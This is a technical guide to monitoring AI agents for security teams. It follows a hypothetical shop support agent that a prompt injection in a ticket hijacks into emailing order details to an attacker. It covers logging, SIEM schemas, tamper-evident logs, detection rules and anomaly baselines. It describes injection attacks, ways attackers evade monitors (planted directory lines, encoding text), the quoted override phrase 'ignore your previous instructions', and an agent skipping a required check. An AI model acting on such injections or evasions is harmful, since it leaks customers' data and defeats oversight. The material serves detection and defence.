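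Sub-agents can make actions hard to attribute even when every record is current. Suppose the support agent starts one sub-agent to translate a ticket and another to look up the order, and both use its token. The logs then list every action under the support agent, so an investigator can't tell which agent acted on the planted text. When agents at several companies pass a request along, the last service may receive only the last agent's identity and not that of the person who started the chain (OpenID Foundation).

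The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that tokens show the whole chain of delegation, that permissions never widen from one agent to the next, and that a common identifier link all the events. However, it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share a service account, even though the first phase of its own adoption plan is to eliminate shared accounts.

The shop would do better to register each kind of sub-agent once, with its own identity, and put the session and run identifiers in every log line. Giving every run of every sub-agent a separate identity would also solve the problem in theory, but Entra allows only 250 agent identities per blueprint when a non-Microsoft platform creates them under its own permissions (Microsoft). At 10,000 sessions a day, the shop would reach that limit in about 36 minutes unless it kept deleting old identities.

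## Recording agent activity and streaming it to the SIEM

The log line that ties the support agent's email to session 7c1e helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Before that person gets an alert, software has to capture the event, convert it to the SIEM's field names, remove secrets, send it, store it and compare it with other events. A fault at any of these steps can lose or alter the record, and later steps can't recover an event that was never captured.

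### Where to capture the event

Four systems could record the email that left the shop at 10:42.

| Capture point | Covers | Misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Ticket text, model output, tool call, result | Whatever a tool does after the call | Anyone who controls the host, including an agent that can write to its own log files |
| Gateway | Name, arguments and result of each call sent through it | The full prompt, and calls that take another route | Gateway administrators |
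| Endpoint sensor | Prompts and tool calls of supported agents on a laptop or server | Unsupported agents, unmanaged machines | A local administrator, or the agent program if it supplies the data |
| System acted upon | The actual recipients and delivery time | Which ticket led to the email | That system's administrators |

The program that runs the model should write the agent's own report, because the model's account of what it did may be wrong or dictated by planted instructions. If the program writes plain lines of text, an attacker can add a false entry to the log by putting a line break in a ticket, followed by text such as "session closed normally". A structured format such as JSON prevents this by marking the whole ticket as a single value.

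A gateway is the natural place to record calls to many tools at once, and Errico and colleagues recommend it as a single point of control. But it covers only the traffic that developers route through it. For example, Trent explains that Microsoft's real-time protection for Agent 365, its management system for agents, applies only to tool calls that go through Microsoft's own MCP service or use MCP tools the customer has registered.

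The endpoint sensor matters most for agents like the one on the returns clerk's laptop. Microsoft's version receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response (Microsoft). It relies on hooks, places where the agent program hands control to outside software, so a modified agent program could presumably withhold or change the data. For agents without hooks, the sensor can inspect network traffic instead. According to Appel, this doesn't work for agents that use HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's transport protocol, or certificate pinning, where a program accepts only certificates it already knows.

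The mail service's delivery log is the hardest of the four for a hijacked agent to falsify, and in the Postmark case it was the only accurate record of the extra recipient. But it doesn't show why the email was sent, so the shop needs both the host's report and the mail service's log. Preferably, the two should have different administrators, so that an intruder can't rewrite both with one stolen password.

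### What a record should contain

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists twelve attributes for each record, including the time, the identity that acted, the prompt and output text, the model version, tokens used, retrieved documents, tool calls and a session identifier. Two others, a confidence score and measures of data drift, suit a classifier better than the support agent, whose model doesn't give a reliable probability for its decision to send an email. The list has no fields for human approval, the authority the agent acted under or the outcome of a permission check, all of which an investigator will ask about.

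This invented record for the 10:42 email adds them:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-24T10:42:18.204Z",
  "source": "agent-host",     "seq": 88213,
  "agent": "support-agent",   "version": 14,   "model": "example-model-5",
  "session": "7c1e",          "step": 17,
  "grant": "G-031",           "granted_by": "h.duarte",
  "ticket": 90551,            "orders_read": [48213],
  "event": "tool_call",       "tool": "mail.send",   "server": "mail-mcp",
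  "to": "addr_9f3c",
  "decision": "allow",        "approved_by": null,
  "result": "accepted",       "message_id": "m-904417",
  "content": "store/7c1e/17", "content_hash": "b81d...",
  "prev_hash": "44a0..."
}
```

The host writes this record after the mail server replies. It also writes a shorter one just before the call, so that a crash between the two still leaves a trace of the attempt. "Accepted" means only that the server reported success. The message identifier lets an analyst find the same email in the delivery log, and "orders_read" records what the agent looked up earlier in the session, so rules can use that information without reassembling the whole trace. The text of the email is stored separately, and the record holds its location and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.

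### Normalisation and the open schemas

A SIEM that also collects logs from the courier, the mail service and a coding tool can't interpret the shop's own field names. Normalisation maps each supplier's names to one common set. Two open projects cover agents, one at the agent's end of the route and the other at the SIEM's.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the telemetry a program emits. They define spans (timed records of single operations) for creating an agent, invoking it, planning, and executing a tool, along with attributes such as `gen_ai.provider.name` and token counts. A separate set covers MCP clients and servers. In June 2026 the project moved all these conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry,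 which sells an AI gateway, but acknowledges that common names don't guarantee that two products can interpret each other's records.

Because the conventions are unfinished, updates to them can break a SOC's detection rules. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a rule that searched for the old name would have stopped matching without an error. The SOC should store the convention version with each record and test its rules after every software update.

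The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) standardises security events at the receiving end, so a login or file deletion looks the same whichever product reported it. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added an `ai_operation` profile, whose attributes describe the model, its token use and the role of each message (AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*). Member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, backed OCSF in December 2025 for ratification as an international standard by June 2026. AWS, whose director of security services led the creation of OCSF, says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together. Until they finish, someone has to write and maintain the mapping between OCSF and OpenTelemetry.

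SIEM vendors also have their own schemas. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, has one for agent events, listed as version 0.1.0 in Microsoft's reference. Its mandatory fields cover the time, the count of events, the product and the schema itself. The agent's ID is only recommended, and the session and tool name are optional, so a record can omit all three and still conform. The schema also has no dedicated field for a tool's arguments. The recipient of the 10:42 email would probably be in a general field for the original request, and a rule would have to extract it from the text. A supplier's promise to support the schema therefore guarantees little about what its records contain, and a deployer should ask for a sample record.

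### Secrets, privacy and access to the logs

Customers write passwords and card numbers into tickets, and agents print access keys while debugging. If the host copies everything to the SIEM, one leaked key ends up in an index, in several backups and on analysts' screens. The shop should redact these secrets before the record leaves its systems, either in the host or in a collector, which is a program that gathers records from several sources and forwards them.

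Pattern matching works well on access keys with a fixed prefix and on card numbers, which contain a check digit, but badly on a password in the middle of an ordinary sentence. The shop can measure how many secrets it misses by planting fake ones in test tickets and searching the SIEM for them.

Email addresses need different treatment, because an investigator has to trace them across records. In the sample, the host has replaced the attacker's address with `addr_9f3c`, which it computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same pseudonym, so a rule can link records that involve the same person without revealing who it is. A hash without a key would offer little protection, because anyone with a customer list could hash every address and look for a match. A few named people hold the key and can recover the real address during an investigation.

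Deciding how much text to keep is harder. The Coalition for Secure AI argues for preserving a model's raw output, because the same input may not produce the same output again. The playbook Microsoft (2026) describes for investigating its AI services starts with metadata: who began an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. For the 10:42 email, metadata would show that the agent read order 48213 and wrote to an address unconnected with it. It would not show whether the ticket contained planted instructions or the agent made a mistake, or whether the email contained anyone's address. The shop needs the text to answer those questions and determine whom it has to notify.

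A central store of customer conversations is an obvious target, and it also contains any instructions attackers have planted. If the SOC uses a language model to summarise logs, those instructions can reach that model too, so the model should have no tools that send data out.

The logs also record what staff do. For browser-based chatbots, Microsoft's endpoint records identify the user, the machine, the addresses visited and the volume of data uploaded, but not the prompts, according to LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*. These records could help the shop find the returns clerk's agent, but a manager could also use them to count how often the clerk uses a chatbot. German works councils have a legal say over technology capable of monitoring employees, and other countries have similar rules. The shop should write down what it collects and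 why, deny line managers access to the logs, and require a case number before anyone opens the text of a session. It should also record each time someone opens that text, in a log that the person can't edit.

### Dropped events and wrong clocks

The collector sends records over an encrypted connection and keeps each one until the SIEM acknowledges it. If the connection fails, the collector stores records locally. At the support agent's average rate, an hour of records takes up about 33 MB, so even a small disk can hold a weekend's records. Retrying sometimes delivers the same record twice, but the source name and sequence number identify the copy. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a record was lost, for example if 88212 and 88214 arrive but 88213 never does.

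Engineers who trace software for performance often deliberately keep only a sample of sessions, which is fine for measuring speed. But if the shop kept one session in ten, it would have only a 10% chance of keeping the trace of that day's hijacked session, so security records should not be sampled. Size limits can also lose evidence, because an attacker can pad a ticket so that the logger cuts it off before the planted instructions. The record should at least state the original length.

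Clock errors make even complete records misleading. If the host's clock runs 40 seconds fast, the mail service will appear to have delivered the email before the agent sent it, and at the average rate about 93 other events will fall between the two times. Synchronising every machine with a time server prevents most of these errors. The SIEM should also record when it receives each record, which exposes a clock that has drifted. Within a session, step numbers give the order of events more reliably than any clock. Message identifiers are better than close timestamps for matching records from different systems.

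### How much to store, and for how long

The support agent produces 200,000 events a day. At 4 KB per event, including text, that is 0.8 GB a day, or 144 GB over 180 days, which fits on a cheap laptop. Metadata alone, like that in the sample record, takes roughly 0.5 KB per event, or 18 GB over 180 days.

The full version can be much larger if the host logs every model call with its entire input, because the agent resends the whole session to the model on each turn. Suppose that a session has 20 events, that every other event is a model call, and that each event adds 4 KB of new text. Logging the entire input each time brings the session to 480 KB instead of 80 KB, and 180 days of sessions to 864 GB. Storing each message once and referring to it by identifier avoids the repetition. However, Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry's earlier practice of emitting a separate event for each message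 flooded long conversations with small events that were hard to query.

Many SIEMs charge by the volume of data they take in, which is one reason to store records in tiers. A hot tier is indexed and quick to search, while a cold tier costs less but may take minutes or hours to return results. The shop could keep all 180 days of metadata in the hot tier and 30 days of text in a separate encrypted store, for a total of 42 GB. When an alert fires, the shop would copy that session's text to the case file, where the 30-day limit doesn't apply. If no alert fires and the shop learns of a hijacking 60 days later, the text will already have been deleted. A deployer who expects slow discovery, perhaps because customers rarely notice the harm, should pay to store text for longer and restrict access to it more tightly.

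The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a 180-day retention setting deletes records one to four days too early. The requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that answers questions about parcels. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Deployers should check the consolidated text for the date in force, because many guides still give the original one.

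Financial firms often face longer retention periods. *Control 3.9*, judeper's guide to monitoring agents with Sentinel, lists the US rules that may apply. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial services requires firms to keep security audit trails for three years and records that reconstruct material financial transactions for five. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, sets a default of six years for records its rules require when no other period applies. These rules are already in force, but whether a particular agent trace counts as such a record depends on what the agent did.

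EU data protection law, by contrast, allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, though it sets no number of days. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention goals when designing the system. That is also the easiest time to separate text from metadata so that each can have its own deletion date.

### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder who hijacks an agent may later want to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes that visible. When the host writes record *n*, it computes

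`h(n) = SHA-256( record(n) + h(n−1) )`

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the plus sign means joining the two pieces of data. The sample record holds the previous value in "prev_hash". Anyone who edits record 88213 changes its hash, which no longer matches the value stored in 88214. Repairing 88214 breaks 88215, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder with full control of the host can recalculate the chain from the edited record onwards, or cut off the end. The shop can limit this by copying the latest hash every few minutes to a system with different administrators. The only records the intruder can then alter undetected are those written since the last copy. Storage that blocks overwriting and deletion of records until a set date gives similar protection with less checking.

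The chain also has to stay valid when text is lawfully deleted. If it covers the text itself, erasing one customer's ticket looks like tampering. In the sample, the chain covers only the metadata and the text's hash, so the shop can delete the text without breaking the chain. For short texts, the hash also needs a secret key, or someone could recover the text by guessing. These measures don't ensure that a record was accurate when it was written.

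### From records to an alert

By 10:43 the SIEM may hold three relevant records: the order database logged a query for order 48213, the host logged the email, and the mail service logged the delivery. The session identifier links the first two records, if the database server stored it, and the message identifier links the host's record to the delivery. The SIEM looks up the order and finds that it belongs to `addr_51be`, while the email went to `addr_9f3c`. A rule that compares the addresses raises an alert with a link to the trace. The collector has to apply the same key to addresses from all three sources, or the comparison will fail for every email.

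By the time the SIEM raises an alert, the attacker's first email has already been sent. The alert can stop later emails, but it is less useful the longer it takes to arrive. According to LevelBlue, agent activity takes minutes to hours to appear in Microsoft's system. Stopping the first email requires a check in the host or the gateway before the call runs.

### The Microsoft set-up in November 2026

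Scalzi's guide for Compass Security, published on 3 November 2026, shows how much configuration is needed to record an agent's activity. It covers Sentinel and Defender XDR, Microsoft's system for detecting and investigating threats. Defender can monitor agents built with Microsoft's agent-building tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry and Copilot Agent Builder), agents from elsewhere that use the Agent 365 software kit, and supported agents on laptops. It does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot, because Microsoft operates them itself. Their activity goes to a separate audit system and can reach Sentinel through that system's own connector.

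If Brandt wrote the support agent in ordinary code, Brandt first has to add the Agent 365 kit. The shop then needs an Agent 365 licence, either as an add-on or as part of Microsoft's E7 plan. Microsoft's security features for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents have also required this licence since 1 July 2026 (Microsoft). LevelBlue warns that a licence has no effect until the shop assigns it to a user.

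In the Defender portal, an administrator turns on "Security for AI" and connects two sources. The Microsoft 365 connector supplies detailed activity records, and the Agent 365 connector supplies alerts and incidents. If only the Agent 365 connector is connected, an alert could arrive with no agent activity to search. Another setting, prompt evidence collection, gives Defender snippets of what users wrote to the agent. Scalzi notes that Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from these snippets. A careful deployer would test the redaction with fake secrets.

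The default rule for real-time protection only audits. Scalzi suggests adding a rule that blocks, applied to all agents with every protection turned on. For agents on laptops, Microsoft recommends auditing first to check accuracy. That order seems better for the support agent too, because a mistaken block leaves customers without an answer. Administrators who set up blocking before July should check it, because existing Agent 365 rules stopped blocking on 1 July and had to be redefined.

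The records arrive in several tables:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| CloudAppEvents | Agent runs, model calls and tool calls, plus verdicts on suspected prompt injection |
| AgentInfo | The inventory of agents |
| BehaviorInfo | Actions that real-time protection audited or blocked |
| SecurityAlert and SecurityIncident | Alerts, and the incidents that group them |
| CopilotActivity | Use of Microsoft's own Copilots |

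Small details can make a query fail or miss runs. Microsoft spells the inventory table "AgentsInfo" on one documentation page and "AgentInfo" on another. In CloudAppEvents, the AgentId field holds the caller's ID, and it contains only zeros when a person starts the run. The support agent's ID would then be in TargetAgentId, so an analyst who searches only AgentId will miss every run that a person started (LevelBlue).

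Much of this was still unfinished in November. Microsoft labels its Defender protections for agents a preview, and Scalzi advises testing the beta protection for laptop agents on a few devices first. On 17 November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a round-up of new features, announced 90 days of built-in retention for Defender data and normalisation of records as they arrive, both in preview. Ninety days is half of what the shop wants, so it would have to copy older records to longer-term storage. In November 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) found that when an outside security check on a Copilot Studio agent didn't respond in time, the agent carried on as if the check had been passed. A deployer should find out whether this still happens before relying on the check.

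### When a source goes silent

In LevelBlue's lab, Microsoft's service accepted agent records for days and returned an HTTP success code each time, but the table meant to store them stayed empty because nobody had connected the Microsoft 365 connector. LevelBlue concludes that only rows in the table prove that monitoring works. An empty table could mean either that the connection is missing or that there was no activity to record.

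The obvious remedy is an alert when a source stops sending, but the right threshold depends on traffic. The support agent starts about seven sessions a minute on average, so five silent minutes in the daytime almost certainly mean a fault. At night, traffic falls to a twentieth of that, or about one new session every three minutes. If sessions start independently, about one in six of the gaps between them will then last at least five minutes by chance.

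To avoid the guesswork, the host sends a heartbeat every minute, a test record that takes the same route as real ones. The SIEM raises an alert if several in a row fail to appear in the table. The permitted gap has to be longer than the normal delay, which in Microsoft's case has to be measured first. For laptops, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) post on endpoint security announced a dashboard that lists devices whose sensors are inactive or have trouble communicating, with a public preview due within weeks.

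Heartbeats can continue while real records disappear, for example when a new version of the agent stops logging one of its tools. Comparing totals catches this. If the mail service delivered 9,940 of the agent's emails yesterday and the host recorded only 9,610, the shop needs to explain the difference of 330.

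## Writing rules for behaviour that is known to be wrong

Once the records reach the SIEM reliably, the simplest way to check them is with a rule, a fixed test that always gives the same result for the same records. Rules suit behaviour the shop can describe in advance, such as giving a refund without permission or sending one customer's details to another.

### From a policy to a rule

Under its inventory entry, the support agent may read orders and email customers but may not give refunds. To turn that policy into a rule, someone has to decide which records and fields would show a breach and which exceptions are legitimate. They also need example sessions, some that should raise an alert and some that shouldn't, so the SOC can retest the rule after every change.

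Violations of some policies can be detected from a single log record. For example, the SIEM can raise an alert whenever the support agent calls a tool that isn't in its inventory entry, even if the gateway refused the call, because the agent's work doesn't require that tool. The agent that compiles returns reports writes only to staff, so the SIEM can also raise an alert when that agent writes to an address outside the shop's own domain. A list of approved domains wouldn't work for the support agent, because its customers use many different mail providers.

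Other policies depend on several records. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules*, the documentation for one widely used SIEM, recommends an ordinary query for a single event, a threshold rule for counting, and a correlation rule for ordered sequences or missing events. Sigma, an open format for sharing rules between SIEMs, has similar rule types. Bitdefender lists one that counts the different values in a field, which the shop could use to flag a session that reads the orders of more than, say, five customers.

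### A sequence rule for the support agent

A first attempt at a rule simply lists the steps of the 10:42 hijacking:

```
RULE order-details-to-stranger, version 1
In one session of support-agent, in this order:
  A  ticket.read   sender is outside the shop
  B  order.read    any order
  C  mail.send     recipient is outside the shop
Then: alert
```

Here are the relevant steps of the hijacked session and of a harmless one that resembles it:

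| | Session 7c1e (hijacked) | Session 8b02 (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ticket from `addr_9f3c` | Ticket from `addr_c410` |
| B | Order 48213, placed by `addr_51be` | Order 48377, placed by `addr_77e2` |
| C | Email to `addr_9f3c` | Email to `addr_c410` |

Version 1 raises an alert on both sessions. It would also raise one on most of the other 10,000 sessions that day, because the agent's job is to read a ticket, look up an order and reply.

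Version 2 adds a condition that the recipient differs from the address on the order. This clears the ordinary sessions, but 7c1e and 8b02 still look the same. In 8b02 the customer had ordered from a private address and wrote in from work. Suppose the shop lets customers add a second address by clicking a link sent to the one on the order, and the account system records the click. Version 3 uses that record:

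```
Then: alert if, for any order B read in the session,
  C.to is not the customer's address on B, and
  the account system has no record, from before C,
    that this customer confirmed C.to
```

Now only 7c1e raises an alert. The confirmation has to come from the account system, because an attacker can write "I have already confirmed this address" in a ticket. The agent must also be unable to write to that system, or planted instructions could make the agent confirm the attacker's address first.

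Version 3 still raises a false alarm if the agent mistypes an order number, opens a stranger's order, corrects itself and answers the right customer. The rule checks whether the agent read the stranger's order before sending the email, but not whether the email contains anything from it. Searching the email for the stranger's name would reduce these false alarms, but an attacker could evade the search by asking the agent to encode the text. The rule also misses an attack in which the agent saves the details in its memory and sends them during a later session.

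### Steps that should have happened

Sometimes a missing record is the sign of trouble. Suppose the shop has registered the returns clerk's desktop agent and now requires a supervisor to approve every refund. A rule can flag any refund with no earlier approval. The approval should match the order and the amount, and it should count for only one refund. Otherwise one approval for £15 could cover a refund of £1,500, or ten refunds of £15.

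*Agents as Software* (2026) has a similar example from online retail. A call to exchange a delivered item can contain every required argument and still be wrong, because the agent never established that the item had arrived, that the replacement was suitable or that the customer had agreed. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent processed video from a car. The agent estimated the camera's movement, skipped the required check of that estimate, and used the estimate to mark moving objects. The final output passed its format check even though it depended on the unverified estimate.

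### Separating a missing step from a missing record

A missing-step rule can raise false alarms when the log is incomplete. If the approval log was down for half an hour, every refund in that period looks unapproved. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a model that treats gaps in the log as a separate question.

The model starts with expectations, which are written rules about events that should occur. Each expectation specifies the event's trigger, its deadline, how many times it should happen, and which sources must have recorded it. Each also has a version and an owner. If the shop changes its refund policy on Tuesday, the SIEM still checks Monday's refunds against the version in force on Monday.

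For every expectation that has fallen due, the monitor asks whether a record matches it, and the answer can be true, false or unknown. It separately asks whether the required sources were working and covered the event at the time, which Brömme calls visibility. The two answers together give one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A record matches | The supervisor approved this refund |
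| Unobserved | Nothing matches, although the sources were working | The approval log was healthy but has no entry |
| Violated | The records establish the opposite | The supervisor refused, and the agent submitted the refund anyway |
| Unknown | A source was down, or the match is unclear | The payment log was offline |

A step marked "unobserved" may still have happened, since the supervisor could have approved the refund by phone. The shop's heartbeats and daily totals would provide much of the information about what was visible to monitoring.

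Brömme also defines a match ratio, the number of observed expectations divided by the number due. Suppose the clerk's agent has submitted five refunds by 15:00, and each needs an approval beforehand and a payment receipt within an hour. The last refund went in at 14:40, so its receipt isn't due yet, which leaves nine expectations. The monitor finds three approvals and three receipts. One approval is unobserved, another is violated, and one receipt is unknown because of the outage:

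`match ratio = 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67`

If the missing receipt arrives at 15:10, the ratio rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, although the refunds have not changed. An afternoon with six observed expectations and three unknown ones would also score 0.67, with no refund known to be wrong. The ratio alone is therefore a poor basis for an alert, and Brömme advises reporting the other states separately.

The paper is conceptual. Brömme did not test an implementation, so there is no evidence yet on how many attacks the model would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The distinction between "we saw no approval" and "we couldn't have seen one" is still worth copying, because it needs only one extra field in an alert and helps the analyst decide whether to check the refund or the log.

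### How rules performed on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured detection by running recordings from two public collections of attacks on agents through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against logical formulas. AgentDojo contains prompt injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, email and chat, along with harmless runs of the same tasks. STAC contains 483 chains of innocent-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one.

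The team wrote five general rules before looking at any results. Each requires an approval before a certain type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. They then wrote two narrower rules that depend on what happened earlier in the run. The one for payments looks for

`transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)`

which means a transfer to payee *p* when *p* had not appeared in the account's data at any earlier point. The other applies the same idea to email recipients.

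| Rules, tested on AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking: moving money without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office tasks: sending data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

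The general rules flagged 71.8% of the chains in STAC, but STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure their false-alarm rate.

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is far too high for automatic blocking. If the shop's sessions behaved like these runs, the rules would flag about 2,900 harmless sessions a day. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to choose runs for human review, but the shop couldn't review that many either. The narrower rules did better because they used context, much as version 3 does. The harmless samples in the table are small, with only 25 banking runs, but the improvement also appeared in a pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models. There, the payee rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged and added no new false alarms.

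The general rules did poorly partly because of the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contained an explicit approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that required approval therefore flagged every action of the relevant type, as a list of keywords would have done. The recordings also had no timestamps, so it was impossible to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" on real runs.

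The team therefore proposes twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and a trust domain that shows how far to trust the data's origin. The shop's record of the 10:42 email lacks the two states, the trust domain and the approval identifier. It has a field for the approver, but without the approval identifier a rule couldn't check which payment the supervisor had agreed to.

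An attacker who knows the rules can exploit weak ones. When the researchers planted a line that looked like a directory entry naming the attacker, the payee rule missed 94% of the attacks it had flagged before, and the recipient rule missed 99%. They fixed this by trusting an address only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. The planted lines then stopped working, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. The fix would not help against an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

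Rules also differ in how early they flag an attack. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule flagged something before the final harmful call. In another 17.7% it flagged only that call, and in the rest it flagged nothing. Processing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. At the slowest rate the team measured, MonPoly would process the support agent's 200,000 daily events in about four seconds, though full records are larger than the stripped-down ones in the test.

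Li and colleagues report much better figures for their own system, VIGIL. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alerts were correct. VIGIL takes its rules from the written instructions of each skill (a packaged set of tools and directions for an agent), so they fit the task more closely than five general rules can. It also follows data from one call to the next. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the runs and the definition of a bad run differ. Violations were also far more common among the 152 runs than hijackings are in the shop's sessions, which makes high precision much easier to reach.

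VIGIL is one of several recent systems of this kind. Another, CaMeLoT, checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts work, according to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). That suits agents that write a plan first, but the support agent doesn't write one.

### Using threat lists to find gaps

People tend to write rules for the last incident they had. A published list of threats helps them notice what they have left out. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by a US non-profit research organisation. It grades each technique by maturity, and the top grade, "Realized", is for those that attackers have used in real incidents. The shop can go through the entries that concern agents and write down which rule, if any, would notice each one:

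| ATLAS technique | Maturity | The shop's rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts planted through a public application, such as a ticket system (AML.T0093) | Demonstrated | Version 3 catches one possible result | Hijackings with other aims |
| Data sent out through an agent's tool (AML.T0086) | Realized | Version 3 | Routes other than the main recipient field |
| Instructions that wait for a later event (AML.T0094) | Demonstrated | None | Version 3 covers only one session |
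| Data destroyed through an agent's tool (AML.T0101) | Realized | Alert on unlisted tools | Deletion with a permitted tool |
| A poisoned tool (AML.T0110) | Realized | Comparison of requested and delivered recipients | Other changes inside a tool |

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, is shorter and broader. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first four entries as hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and compromised suppliers. The fifth is unexpected code execution, and the sixth concerns memory and context (Giskard (2025)). The list is short enough to work well for a first meeting with the agent's owner, while ATLAS is specific enough to test rules against. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report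 more than 45 new ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work and a move to monthly releases, so a table like the one above needs regular updating.

A filled-in table can overstate how much the rules detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) makes this point about ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Security teams often colour a technique green once any rule has its label. But if attackers can carry out the technique in eight distinct ways and the rules detect two, coverage is two out of eight. The support agent could send out order details through the main recipient field, the copy field, the blind-copy field or a task for the courier's agent. If version 3 reads only the main field, it covers one of these four routes.

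Feffer also asks how easily an attacker could avoid a rule and how well it separates attacks from normal work. A search for "ignore your previous instructions" in tickets is easy to avoid, since anyone can rephrase the sentence. An alert on every external email is hard to avoid for someone stealing data by email, but it doesn't separate theft from normal work. Checking the recipient against the customer's address on the order does reasonably well on both criteria, because the attacker wants the details sent to a different address.

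### Where rules break down

Renaming a tool can silently disable a rule, just as renaming a field can. If the mail server's supplier renames `mail.send` to `messages.send`, the alert on unlisted tools should catch the change unless someone adds the new name to the inventory without updating version 3. A stronger safeguard is to replay a fake hijacked session through the SIEM every day and check that the alert arrives.

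Matching tool names loosely can misclassify actions. Kekatos and colleagues at first identified approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "slack", so adding someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to about 70%. A deployer should assign each tool to a type of action by hand, which is quick for an agent with three tools.

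Exceptions accumulate more slowly. The courier's claims team needs order details, so someone exempts the courier's whole domain from version 3. Exemptions for a gift-wrapping partner and then a marketplace follow. A year later the rule has a dozen exceptions, and nobody remembers the reason for half of them. An attacker who takes over one mailbox at the courier can then receive order details without setting off the alert. Each exception should cover as few addresses as possible and have an owner and an expiry date. Counting how many alerts each one suppresses will show which are no longer in use.

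Some harm falls outside every rule. In the STAC test, 136 of the 483 chains ended in an action that none of the five general rules covered, such as a calendar change or an edit to a spam filter. The same rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection in which much of the harm lies in what the agent writes. The support agent could promise a customer compensation that the shop doesn't offer, in an email to the right address about the right order, and version 3 would not flag it. The shop can write a rule for that after it happens, but to catch the first case, the SOC would need a way to spot sessions that look unusual without knowing in advance what is wrong with them.

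## Detecting unusual behaviour with statistics and models

When the support agent promises compensation that the shop doesn't offer, it doesn't break any rule the SOC has written, but a statistical detector might still flag the session. The detector scores every session by how far it departs from normal, or how closely it resembles an attack, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Many harmless sessions are also unusual, which can cause false alarms.

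### Baselines for each agent

The simplest scores come from counting. The SOC picks quantities already in the log, measures them over a few weeks of ordinary work, and looks for sessions outside the usual range. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses ten such quantities. Four are counts of the calls in a session, the different tools, the immediate repeats, and the calls to tools with words such as "send" or "delete" in their names. Two are ratios derived from these counts. The last four are the average and maximum number of arguments and the average and maximum length of results. A deployer would add timing, such as the hour of the session and the gaps between calls.

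Suppose the shop counts order queries per session over 30 days, or 300,000 sessions. Most sessions have one or two queries, and 60 have more than eight. An alert at nine queries should fire about twice a day. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require assuming that the data follow a particular distribution, and the SOC knows roughly how many alerts to expect. But each additional quantity monitored adds alerts, so ten quantities with thresholds set for the same alert rate could produce up to 20 a day.

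The security operations centre (SOC) needs a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each agent. It should also keep totals across sessions, because 30 tickets from one address in an hour may be suspicious even if each looks ordinary. Unless the SOC measures rates per ticket, a baseline from October will make the busy week before Christmas look like an attack. A new model or new standing instructions can change an agent's behaviour overnight, and the SOC then has to collect a new baseline. If an attacker is already active during that collection, the new baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

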